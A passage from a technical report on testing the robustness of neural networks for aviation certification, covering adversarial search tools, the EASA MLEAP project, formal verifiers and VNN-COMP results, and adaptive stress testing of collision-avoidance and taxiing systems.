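| NRTK | Blur, noise and sensor effects at chosen levels | Image classifiers and object detectors | Good for natural changes, but does not search pixel by pixel |
| safeAI-kit | Evaluation of data, performance, robustness, uncertainty and explanations | Models in the ONNX exchange format | Most of its methods need only outputs |

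The last entry comes from the German company IABG, which delivers its results to the customer as a report. EDA's description reads partly like marketing and gives no test results.

For this detector, a plain projected gradient search with corner error as the loss is a better starting point than AutoAttack, the best-known benchmark tool. AutoAttack is useful for classifiers because it leaves the user few settings to get wrong, but its losses compare the scores of different classes, and the landing aid's second network has no classes.

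How well a tool is maintained can change between the time a team chooses it and the certification review, which may be years later. Before adopting a tool, the team should check the date of its latest numbered release, whether it runs with the team's current machine-learning framework, and whether anyone answers bug reports. The team should also archive the tool with its dependencies and random seeds, because recording the version and settings, as Daedalean did, is not enough if development of the tool stops.

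Research prototypes are riskier. EASA lists DeepXplore, DeepTest and Adapt among the most advanced tools for finding corner cases, but notes that the prototypes behind academic papers are not always available. All three tools try to increase the number of neurons activated, a measure that AVSI did not find persuasive.

### What MLEAP found

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the MLEAP project for EASA from May 2022 to May 2024. Their findings do not bind EASA. Numalis sells Saimple, one of the formal verification tools that the project rated highly, so those ratings need independent confirmation.

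The clearest numbers on image disturbances come from a small classifier that looks for craters to help a spacecraft land. It takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels and was more than 95% accurate. The team used a modified version of ERAN, an academic verification tool, to prove that the classification would stay the same under every change in a given set.

When every pixel could vary by one grey level, the tool's more precise method proved 1,212 of 1,312 images stable, or 92%. At two grey levels, it proved only 157 stable, or 12%. The team then tested a disturbance that occurs in space, a streak of radiation across the image. About half of the images were provably stable even when pixels on the streak could take any value from black to white.

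The shape of the permitted change mattered far more than its size. This classifier would look almost worthless under a requirement written as "two grey levels on every pixel". A requirement based on streaks would give a more useful picture and show that one of the two classes was much weaker, with 25% of its images provably stable under the strongest streaks, compared with 68% for the other.

However, an image without a proof does not necessarily have a failure, because the verification tool may have approximated too loosely. At two grey levels, 1,155 images were left undecided, and an adversarial search could have resolved many of them by finding actual failures. Slides that EASA (2024) published in July list a comparison of the two methods as future work. The comparison would have taken little effort, and without it nobody knows how fragile the classifier is.

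The project also tested a detector of dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The team blurred the photographs in several directions and changed their brightness. Performance on one class of dent dropped sharply. Another class seemed to withstand the changes better, but probably only because the detector performed poorly on it to begin with. In a separate test of removing training data, accuracy on that class started at an average of only about 0.1, which left little room for it to fall.

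Robustness results mean little until a model performs adequately on ordinary inputs, and the detector did not yet do so. In the project's proof of concept, it reached 41% on lightning strikes and 62% on dents, against a target of 95%.

A third study tested speech recognition for air traffic control by altering the speed of recordings. The team concluded that this alone was not enough to assess robustness. Testing also needed more recordings and disturbances more specific to air traffic control, and an expert would have to judge some of the results. The slides also compare the effect of noise across accents, because a test of noise alone would miss any difference between them.

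Unusual instability in a heart-rhythm classifier led the team to wrongly labelled data. Training a clothing classifier on slightly rotated images made it more stable under small rotations but helped little against random noise. Because retraining on one kind of failure may leave others in place, the whole set of searches has to be run again afterwards.

EASA's slides rate the risk of difficulty as low for LM-12 (stability), medium for LM-13 (robustness) and high for LM-11 (stability of training). The low rating assumes a suitable operational design domain. The project's documents do not distinguish LM-12 from LM-13 consistently, since the slides place the streak tests under LM-13 and the report places them under LM-12. An applicant should agree with the authority in advance which tests support which objective.

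### How results mislead

A weak attack can easily make a network look more robust than it is. An attack with too few steps, too large a step or a single starting point can miss failures, as the one-step method missed the dip.

A subtler problem is that the gradient may contain no useful information. Suppose the three-input component first rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 (an implemented model might round more finely to save memory). Very small changes to an input now have no effect, so every slope is zero. The gradient methods leave the input at (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and report a score of 0.08 with no failure. But the component still fails at (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), with a score of −0.04, so rounding has not made it any safer.

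A few checks expose most weak searches:

- Increase the permitted change until the image could become anything. The search should then find failures almost everywhere, and if it does not, the search is broken.
- Double the number of steps and starting points. If the number of failures rises noticeably, the first run was too short.
- Compare with a black-box search. A gradient search that does worse probably has a gradient problem.
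- Run the tool on a case with a known answer. In the linear example, the smallest change per input that brings the score to zero is 0.08/1.2, or about 0.067. A correct tool should find a failure just above that value and none below it.

The opposite mistake is to report failures on images the camera could never produce. A search may alter individual pixel values in the runway crop after the software has cropped and resized the photograph. The result may be a crop that no change in the light entering the lens could produce, particularly if neighbouring pixels or the three colours change in unrelated ways. It is safer to alter the full camera image and pass it through the cropping and resizing code used in flight.

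Testing sequences of images also separates brief errors from persistent ones. At 70 knots and six images a second, the aircraft moves 6 metres between frames, and the code after the network smooths its output. A pattern tuned to one frame will be out of place in the next. But dirt on the lens or a failed row of pixels stays in the same place in every image and can cause the same kind of error throughout an approach.

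### Do small pixel changes matter in flight?

There is a good argument that pixel attacks have little to do with flight safety. Weather and sensor noise could shift the 49,152 input values in the worst direction only by chance, which the factor of 384 suggests is unlikely. Someone able to rewrite individual pixels between the camera and the network has already broken into the avionics and could insert a false runway instead. On this view, engineers should spend their time on haze, glare and parallel runways.

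One response is to measure average risk instead of the worst case. Guillaume Vidot derived bounds on the average error over possible disturbances, for models that combine several votes, in his doctoral thesis *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), prepared with Airbus. For the toy component under uniform noise, the average failure rate is 1 in 36, while the worst case is certain failure. The average is closer to what a safety assessment needs if the assumed distribution of disturbances is right, but it is not useful for assessing the risk from a deliberate attacker.

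The argument for pixel attacks is that they measure how close a model is to failing, even if the attacked image never occurs in practice. A larger, natural change may push the output in the same direction. An image that the model gets wrong after a tiny change is also worth checking, because it may be mislabelled or come from a poorly covered part of the data. EASA's LM-13 calls for adversarial cases, so an applicant who leaves them out will have to explain why.

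There is a convincing case for using pixel attacks as a diagnostic, but a weak one for using them as a pass criterion unless the safety or security assessment identifies a way for such changes to occur. For MLEAP's crater classifier, a test that changed each pixel by at most two grey levels would have largely decided the result while leaving out the streaks that the camera would actually record. A sensible plan for the runway detector would base most of the requirements on natural changes and patches, and use pixel searches during development to find images worth investigating. Testing combinations of conditions that develop over a whole approach requires a search in flight simulation.

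### How mature the tools are

The tools vary in how well they are maintained. Numbered releases of ART, Foolbox and NRTK make it possible to identify exactly what a team ran. AutoAttack is closer to research code, and many corner-case tools are prototypes. None of them comes with a commitment to support one version for the life of an aircraft, so the project has to provide that support itself.

Test tools for image classifiers can be checked well against known answers, because researchers have run AutoAttack on many published models and a new user can try to reproduce their figures. Networks that output positions have far less to compare with, so a team would have to build its own test cases with planted faults. For natural changes such as haze or glare, the check is to compare the simulated effect with the real one, which requires flight data.

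Worst-case testing has seen limited use on realistic avionics. MLEAP's damage detector and speech recogniser are real aviation applications, but neither controls an aircraft, and the project's most detailed image results come from a 32-by-32-pixel classifier. This work shows that the methods run on aviation models, but not that the results would satisfy a certifier for a landing function.

Certification credit is the weakest point of worst-case testing. MLEAP was a research project, and the Collins agreement gave no credit to any testing tool. Finding failures is still useful, because an engineer can replay a failing image without trusting the tool that found it. But a claim that the search found no failures depends on the tool, which may need qualification if a developer wants that claim to replace a required verification activity.

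## Proving robustness by formal verification

A formal verification tool, or verifier, has to account for every input in a stated set, whereas an attack needs to find only one bad input. The verifier cannot run the network on every input, because there are infinitely many numbers between any two brightness levels, so it calculates with whole ranges of values at once.

The engineer supplies the network, the set of permitted inputs and a property that the outputs must have. For a classifier, the usual property is local robustness. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) defines a network as ε-locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same class to every input whose values each lie within ε of those in x₀. For the runway detector, the property would be an error limit, such as two pixels per corner.

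A verifier run can end in three ways. "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) is the good result despite its name, because it means that no permitted input violates the property. "SAT" (satisfiable) means that at least one does, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier runs out of time or stops without an answer, and the question stays open.

### Bounding the output

Most verifiers are built around the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common type of neuron that passes positive inputs through and replaces negative ones with zero (ReLU(x) = max(0, x)). The neuron is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. The rest of a ReLU network consists of weighted sums.

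Take a toy network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

This is the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 1.5.

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, passes a range through the network one operation at a time. If x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but does not prove y ≤ 1.5, because the calculation allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

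Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins its end points. Likewise, ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the requirement.

Splitting the input range at x = 0 also proves that y ≤ 1 for every permitted x. If x is at least 0, the second neuron is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first neuron is off and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Within each case, even plain intervals give the exact answer.

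Linear bounds can still be too loose. Consider

z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

The largest value of z is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Intervals give z ≤ 1. For linear bounds, the subtracted neuron needs a line below it, and ReLU(u) never falls below a·u for any slope a from 0 to 1. This gives

z ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2a(x − 0.5)

At a = 0.25, x cancels and the bound is 0.75, the lowest that any slope gives, so a requirement of z ≤ 0.6 would remain unproved. After a split at x = 0, both neurons are off in one half, so z = 0. In the other half, the first neuron's output is exactly x, and a = 0.5 gives z ≤ 0.5.

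| Method | Bound on y (true maximum 1) | Bound on z (true maximum 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 |
| Linear bounds | 1 | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds with one split at x = 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Leading verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting the problem into cases, and they process many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. Some also use gradients to choose the slopes of the bounds, as an attack uses gradients to choose pixel changes.

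### Why the cases multiply

If every neuron is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is one linear formula, and its largest value is easy to find. The difficulty is the number of on/off patterns, which can reach 2ⁿ for n neurons. This happens, for example, when n separate inputs each range from −1 to 1 and each feeds its own neuron, because every combination of positive and negative inputs produces a different pattern. With 10 neurons there are 1,024 patterns, and with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

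A good verifier examines only a small fraction of these patterns. In the first toy network, the two neurons are never on together, which rules out one of the four patterns. In larger networks, many neurons stay on or stay off across the whole permitted set, so the verifier doesn't need to split on them. When linear bounds settle a case, the verifier doesn't divide it further. A larger permitted change lets more neurons switch, so the run time depends on the size of the change as well as the size of the network.

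Levy and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Practical cases are often easier. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe 100 networks that encode logic puzzles, a standard source of hard problems. Three tools solved all of them. But even the winning tool failed to solve 22% of cases in another set, where the networks had been rewritten to compute the same function with more neurons that can switch.

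### ACAS Xu and the first proofs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its logic was originally a large table that scored each possible advisory in each situation. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and five outputs that give a score for each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. At about 13,000 parameters per network and four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks take up roughly 2.3 megabytes.

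Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives answers for all the situations between the entries. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues addressed this with Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method, a standard method for linear problems, to ReLU neurons. It considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary. They wrote ten properties for the networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a set value when an intruder is far away and much slower. Such a property covers a whole region of flight situations, whereas a local robustness property covers only the surroundings of one recorded input.

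The first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Tool developers have used the networks as a benchmark ever since. The competition's version now has 186 cases, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. These are research networks, but they violated the property in a quarter of the cases even though they had an exact table to learn from, which is a good reason to run such checks.

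ACAS Xu benchmarks no longer distinguish the best tools, at least on the yes-or-no question of whether any permitted input violates a property. Measuring what share of permitted inputs violates it is much harder. Levy and colleagues report that an exact counting method had not finished on ACAS Xu benchmarks after 24 hours. Their statistical estimate took less than 16 minutes and, on models small enough for both methods, differed from the exact answer by no more than 1%. The estimate is useful for comparing models but too coarse where failure rates must be far below 1%.

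### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, came first of 13 tools, followed by vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2025 results on selected benchmarks.

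| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 | 87.5% |
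| VGG-16 images | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Collins Aerospace benchmark | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and α,β-CROWN failed to solve three-eighths of those cases even though each input value could change by only one grey level. Five tools solved every case in another benchmark, whose networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The solve rate also counts both proofs and counterexamples. All six answers on the Collins Aerospace benchmark are counterexamples, which an attack might have found too.

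*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes formal verification as intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The VGG-16 result is a counterexample to that general limit, although it rests on only 18 cases, some of which change a single pixel. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks and removed images that a simple method could already verify, so the solve rate would probably be higher on an ordinary sample of images.

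Daedalean's second network has slightly fewer weights than the CIFAR-100 networks, but its runway crop has 16 times as many input values. If each value could vary separately by 20 grey levels, a proof would probably be infeasible. With a uniform brightness offset, only one number varies. Testing all 41 whole-number offsets covers every case for a given image, so a verifier would add little when checking that requirement. A verifier is more useful when there are too many cases to run but the permitted changes are still small or simple.

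### Airbus's taxiing classifier

The most relevant aviation study is *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024), by a team from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus. The team examined a prototype neural network that classifies objects seen from a taxiing aircraft as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The images came from videos that Airbus recorded on 400 flights. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and takes 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly, and the team tried to verify robustness only for those.

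The verifier was Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The team defined three kinds of change on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1:

- noise, where every pixel varies separately by up to ε;
- brightness, where the same amount b is added to every pixel;
- contrast, where each pixel x becomes μ + c(x − μ), with a fixed middle value μ and a factor c near 1.

Marabou accepts ranges for individual inputs, so the team expressed brightness by adding an extra input neuron, b, connected to every pixel with a weight of 1. Contrast multiplies the pixel values by c, which Marabou can handle only if the pixel values are constants, so the team needed a separate network for each image. For the same reason, they could not readily combine contrast with noise.

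The team saved time by reusing answers. If a brightness range of ±0.2 is safe, so is ±0.1, and any counterexample within ±0.1 also lies within ±0.2. For combinations of noise and brightness, this answered 59% of the questions without another run.

| Permitted change | Images proved | Share | Average time per completed proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 | 98% | 80 seconds |
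| Brightness ±0.5 | 958 of 1,097 | 87% | 84 seconds |
| Contrast ±0.1 | 1,103 of 1,145 | 96% | 19 seconds |
| Contrast ±0.5 | 839 of 1,145 | 73% | 29 seconds |
| Contrast ±0.9 | 241 of 1,145 | 21% | 64 seconds |
| Noise ±0.05 | 235 of 1,097 | 21% | 5 minutes |
| Noise ±0.1 | 14 of 1,097 | 1% | 31 minutes |

The averages make the method look better than it is because they exclude runs that did not finish. The team allowed more than six hours per question and 80 hours per image. 48 images exceeded the overall limit, so some rows include only 1,097 images. At a noise level of 0.05, about 13 grey levels, Marabou found counterexamples for 325 images and reached no conclusion for nearly half.

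Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, which they find somewhat reassuring because outdoor light is hard to predict. The definitions explain some of the difference, since a uniform shift of 0.05 is one of the many changes that noise of ±0.05 allows. But they do not explain all of it, because the classifier withstood brightness shifts ten times as large as the noise that made it fail. Airbus will not use the network in its current form in its products.

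For a certifier, the brightness result is encouraging but narrow. The 958 images with a proof at ±0.5 are 71% of the full test set, which includes misclassified images. Each proof covers only one photograph and its variations, so a new photograph of the same aircraft from a few metres further away needs its own proof. This is what EASA means when it calls current methods local.

### Proofs and real images

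The permitted set in a proof is defined mathematically, and real images may fall outside it. The brightness set in the taxiing study has no cut-off at black or white. A real camera saturates, so bright areas of an overexposed image lose their detail while the rest keeps getting lighter. The set does not include such an image, so the proof does not cover it. The team also applied the changes after reducing each image to 32 by 32 pixels, so the proofs do not cover how the reduction affects a disturbance.

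A verifier that handles contrast can also handle haze that is equally thick across the whole image, because the contrast formula is the same as the haze formula used for testing, with c as the share of light that gets through and μ as the brightness of the haze. The effect of real haze varies with distance, so each pixel follows its own curve as visibility changes. The engineer first has to enclose those curves between straight lines, which makes the set larger and the proof harder.

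Robustness to camera movement is harder to prove because movement changes which part of the scene each pixel records. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers it, and the best tools solved 99 or 100 of its 100 cases. But the benchmark allows only very small movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The pitching aircraft in the motion-blur example turns through 40 times that angle during one exposure.

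Another approach adds a second neural network that generates the camera image from a few numbers and feeds it to the network under test. The verifier treats the two as one network. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this for an aircraft taxiing controller. Its four inputs are the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. In 2025, six tools solved all 60 cases. The method covers ranges of aircraft positions instead of changes to single photographs, but only for images the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a wet taxiway, the proof does not cover one, so someone has to show that the generated images are realistic and complete enough.

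### Rounding errors

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. The order of additions can change the last digits of a result, and that order may differ between processors. Even if a verifier proves that a corner error is at most 2 pixels, the error on the flight computer might be 2.000001 pixels.

That error is harmless in itself, but it makes borderline answers unreliable. In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing a discrepancy of 10⁻⁶. In 2026, they ran every submitted counterexample with one fixed version of the software and put results within 10⁻⁴ of the limit in a separate category. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every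 implementation.

Rounding in the verifier's own calculations can also make a bound slightly too low. PyRAT's developers say it allows for this when it runs on a CPU. An engineer can also leave a margin, for example by proving an error limit of 1.9 pixels when the requirement is 2. The margin must cover the difference between the trained and implemented models, which may include lower-precision weights as well as rounding.

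### False proofs

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain mistakes. Replaying a false counterexample exposes it, but a false proof looks exactly like a true one.

The clearest evidence that verifiers can report invalid proofs comes from SoundnessBench, a set of cases in which the α,β-CROWN team deliberately hid counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. None of the cases has a valid proof, but of the 50 used in 2025, NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 and CORA for 18. Both tools earned points for these results under the scoring with no tolerance and were penalised only under the second scoring. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in all 50 cases, but its own team had designed the test.

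On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported 190 proofs from 200 cases, far more than any other tool, and the second scoring marked 19 of them as wrong. NNV's developers say that one of its methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the result. SobolBox reports that a property holds when a search has found no violation, and its developer calls these answers unsound. The second scoring counted 437 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

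Running two verifiers that use different methods would catch some false proofs. A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to output its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. One version of Marabou does this, and Elboher and colleagues plan to use it.

### Whether the property was the right one

A correct proof of the wrong property can be worse than no proof, because it looks convincing. For example, a classifier that labels every image "aircraft" satisfies local robustness. The taxiing study avoids this problem by checking robustness only around correctly classified images.

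Properties for object detectors are harder to write. One VNN-COMP benchmark requires at least one box to predict the same object with enough confidence after the image changes. As described, it sets no limit on how far the box may move, so a runway detector could satisfy it and still guide an aircraft to the wrong place.

Similarly, a proof that ACAS Xu's score for "clear of conflict" stays low in certain situations covers only a single decision. It does not show that a series of such decisions keeps two aircraft apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft fly and how the intruder responds. The engineer has to trace each property to a system requirement, as with any other test, and use other evidence for hazards that no property covers.

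### Maturity of the verifiers

Of the tools reviewed here, verifiers have the best test problems with known answers. A team can use SoundnessBench and the logic puzzles to check a verifier before relying on it, and these tests have already exposed false proofs. For a runway detector, the team would still have to build its own test cases, as it would for an attack tool.

Maintenance is less reassuring. Most tools come from university groups, and some need commercial software such as MATLAB or the optimiser Gurobi. Several have nonetheless entered the competition year after year, and the 2026 report identifies most entries by exact code version. Marabou, Saimple and ERAN (which MLEAP used for its crater classifier) did not enter in 2025 or 2026, so the competition offers no recent comparison between them and the leading tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was developed in two months with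 Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Its placing does not show whether its development records would satisfy a certifier.

The ACAS Xu networks, the model for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts and the Airbus classifier all come from real aviation problems. Of these, only the classifier works on images, and it takes 1,024 input values, compared with 49,152 for the runway crop.

Neither the competition reports nor the taxiing study mentions an authority giving certification credit for a proof. The most plausible claim for credit today would be limited, for example that no uniform brightness shift of up to 0.1 changes the class of any of 1,073 named images. Such a claim could support part of a stability argument under LM-12. Its value would depend on which images were chosen, whether the verified network matches the one on the aircraft, and whether there is reason to trust the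 verifier.

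## Searching for failures in flight simulation

An attack or a proof on a single image doesn't show what the aircraft will do next. A landing or taxiing system operates in a closed loop, in which each output moves the aircraft and so changes the next image. To find out which errors endanger the aircraft, engineers have to run the component with the rest of the system in a simulator and search for failures there.

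### One bad image and a run of bad images

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots who taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each camera image, and conventional code confirms the sign if the network reports it in at least 6 of 12 images. The safety assessment allows one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images is about 1 in 20,000, well within the limit.

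That result depends heavily on errors being independent from one image to the next. Suppose low sun hides the sign throughout one approach in ten, and the network makes no other errors. The network still misses the sign in 10% of images, but the system now misses it on 10% of approaches, about 2,000 times as often as with independent errors.

Errors in image-based estimates are a poor guide to whether an aircraft is in danger. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes wrong position estimates in a simulated aircraft that did not harm the system as a whole. But certain sequences of small errors can push an aircraft off course.

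### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulation for the most likely way to reach a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Engineers connect the component to a simulator of the aircraft, its sensors, the pilot and the surroundings, and define what counts as a failure.
2. They choose the disturbances that the search may control, such as gusts or another pilot's manoeuvres, and use data or expert judgement to give each a probability.
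3. They write a reward that favours failures first and likely disturbances second.
4. An algorithm picks a disturbance at every time step, runs the simulation to the end, and uses the reward to choose better disturbances in the next run.

The objective is

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), provided that s_T is a failure

where sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t, xₜ is the disturbance at that step, and p is its probability. Without the probabilities, the search would return useless answers. A pilot who swerves into another aircraft at the last second can defeat any collision-avoidance system.

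Reinforcement learning algorithms add up rewards, so the reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end of a run, the algorithm receives a bonus if there was a failure, or a penalty that grows with how far the run was from one. A near miss is therefore penalized less than an uneventful flight, which guides the search toward failures.

Suppose a learned landing controller has three images left before touchdown. After each image, an error pushes the aircraft 0, 1 or 2 metres to the right, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Before each new push, the controller removes half of the offset. Touching down at least 2.5 metres off the centreline is a failure and earns the search 20 points. For any other landing, the search loses 10 points for each metre short of 2.5.

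| Pushes (metres) | Final offset (metres) | Probability | Sum of logarithms | End reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.729 | −0.3 | −25 | −25.3 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0.0162 | −4.1 | −5 | −9.1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.5 | 0.00144 | −6.5 | +20 | 13.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3.5 | 0.000008 | −11.7 | +20 | 8.3 |

No single push can cause a failure, but eight of the 27 possible sequences do. The sequence 0, 1, 2 has the best total. Order matters, because reversing that sequence to 2, 1, 0 leaves the aircraft only 1 metre off. A search for the worst case would return 2, 2, 2, which is 180 times less likely than 0, 1, 2. Random simulation would need about 418 runs on average to produce any of the eight failures.

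A computer can check 27 sequences one by one, but 50 steps with three choices each give about 7 × 10²³. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. At each branching point it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c · √( ln N / n )

Q is the average reward that followed this disturbance, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the algorithm tried this disturbance there, and c sets how strongly the algorithm favours rarely tried disturbances. Once a run leaves the known part of the tree, the simulator draws the remaining disturbances at random. In the landing example, runs ending in a large push score better, so the algorithm would soon try variations on them until it found 0, 1, 2.

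The algorithm can work by choosing only the seeds, the numbers that set the simulator's random-number generator at each step, so it needs no access to the simulator's internals. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so an engineer can replay any failure.

### Stress tests of ACAS X

The main aviation use so far has been on ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS, which airliners already carried. The FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state the testers could not see.

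Like the original ACAS Xu, these prototypes used precomputed tables rather than neural networks. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks as a more recent research method for compressing such tables.

Failure here means a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. For the last two rows of the table below, the algorithm ran both systems side by side and searched for cases where only one failed.

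| Search | Starting situations | Runs for each start | Near-collisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS Xa | 100 | 2,000 | In 18 starts |
| Three aircraft with ACAS Xa | 100 | 1,000 | In 25 starts |
| ACAS Xa fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 28, from 10 starts |
| TCAS fails, ACAS Xa does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 39, from 22 starts |

Lee and colleagues also ran random simulation for the same computing time as the two-aircraft search. Random simulation found no near-collisions at any of the time limits they tried.

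The team chose starting conditions likely to lead to a near-collision and then steered the flights towards one, so the 18 cases in 100 are not a failure rate. In about 6 million randomly simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS Xa and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS.

In one of the failures, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to react to an advisory. The pilot then followed the instruction to climb, but was by then below the other aircraft. Other failures needed a fast turn combined with a steep descent, or a pilot who first flew against the advisory.

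The most useful result involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then directed them all to fly at the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, who used them to assess the remaining risk. The researchers do not name a design change that the search alone prompted. For many of the failures, a change might have done more harm than good, since earlier alerts would resolve some extremely rare encounters but cause more unnecessary alerts in ordinary ones.

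NASA researchers have since tested a prototype collision avoidance system for small drones, as described in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*. Agogino says in *AI Verification Tools* that NASA's AdaStress software can find previously unknown failure conditions in such a system, though his slides don't include counts.

### Two learned taxiing controllers

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied the method to a neural network that steers a Cessna along a taxiway in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. The network receives one greyscale image a second, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

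The disturbances were changes to pixel values. Searching over 128 pixels at every step would have been impractical, so the search chose only the size and direction of the change. The verifier Marabou then computed which image within that limit would alter the steering most. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the search found no failure with changes of up to 0.027 per pixel. At 0.028, about 7 grey levels, it found changes that steered the aircraft 10 metres off the centreline in 26 steps.

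With changes of 0.035, steering errors in one direction were not enough to push the aircraft off the taxiway, so the search turned it right and then sharply left. When smaller changes were also allowed, the search made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway. Random noise of the same size never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline, even with 5,000 images tried at each step.

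The images also suggested a cause for the failures, because the steering was easiest to disturb when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between its painted dashes. When the team replayed the disturbances from different points along the taxiway, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge. Tests of single images could have shown that the steering was easy to disturb in these gaps, but not that a series of errors could take the aircraft off the taxiway.

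Boeing's experimental TaxiNet has a similar task. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) varied conditions that could occur in service, namely the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading, rather than altering the camera images directly. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates simulated tests and measures how close each run comes to violating a requirement. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run.

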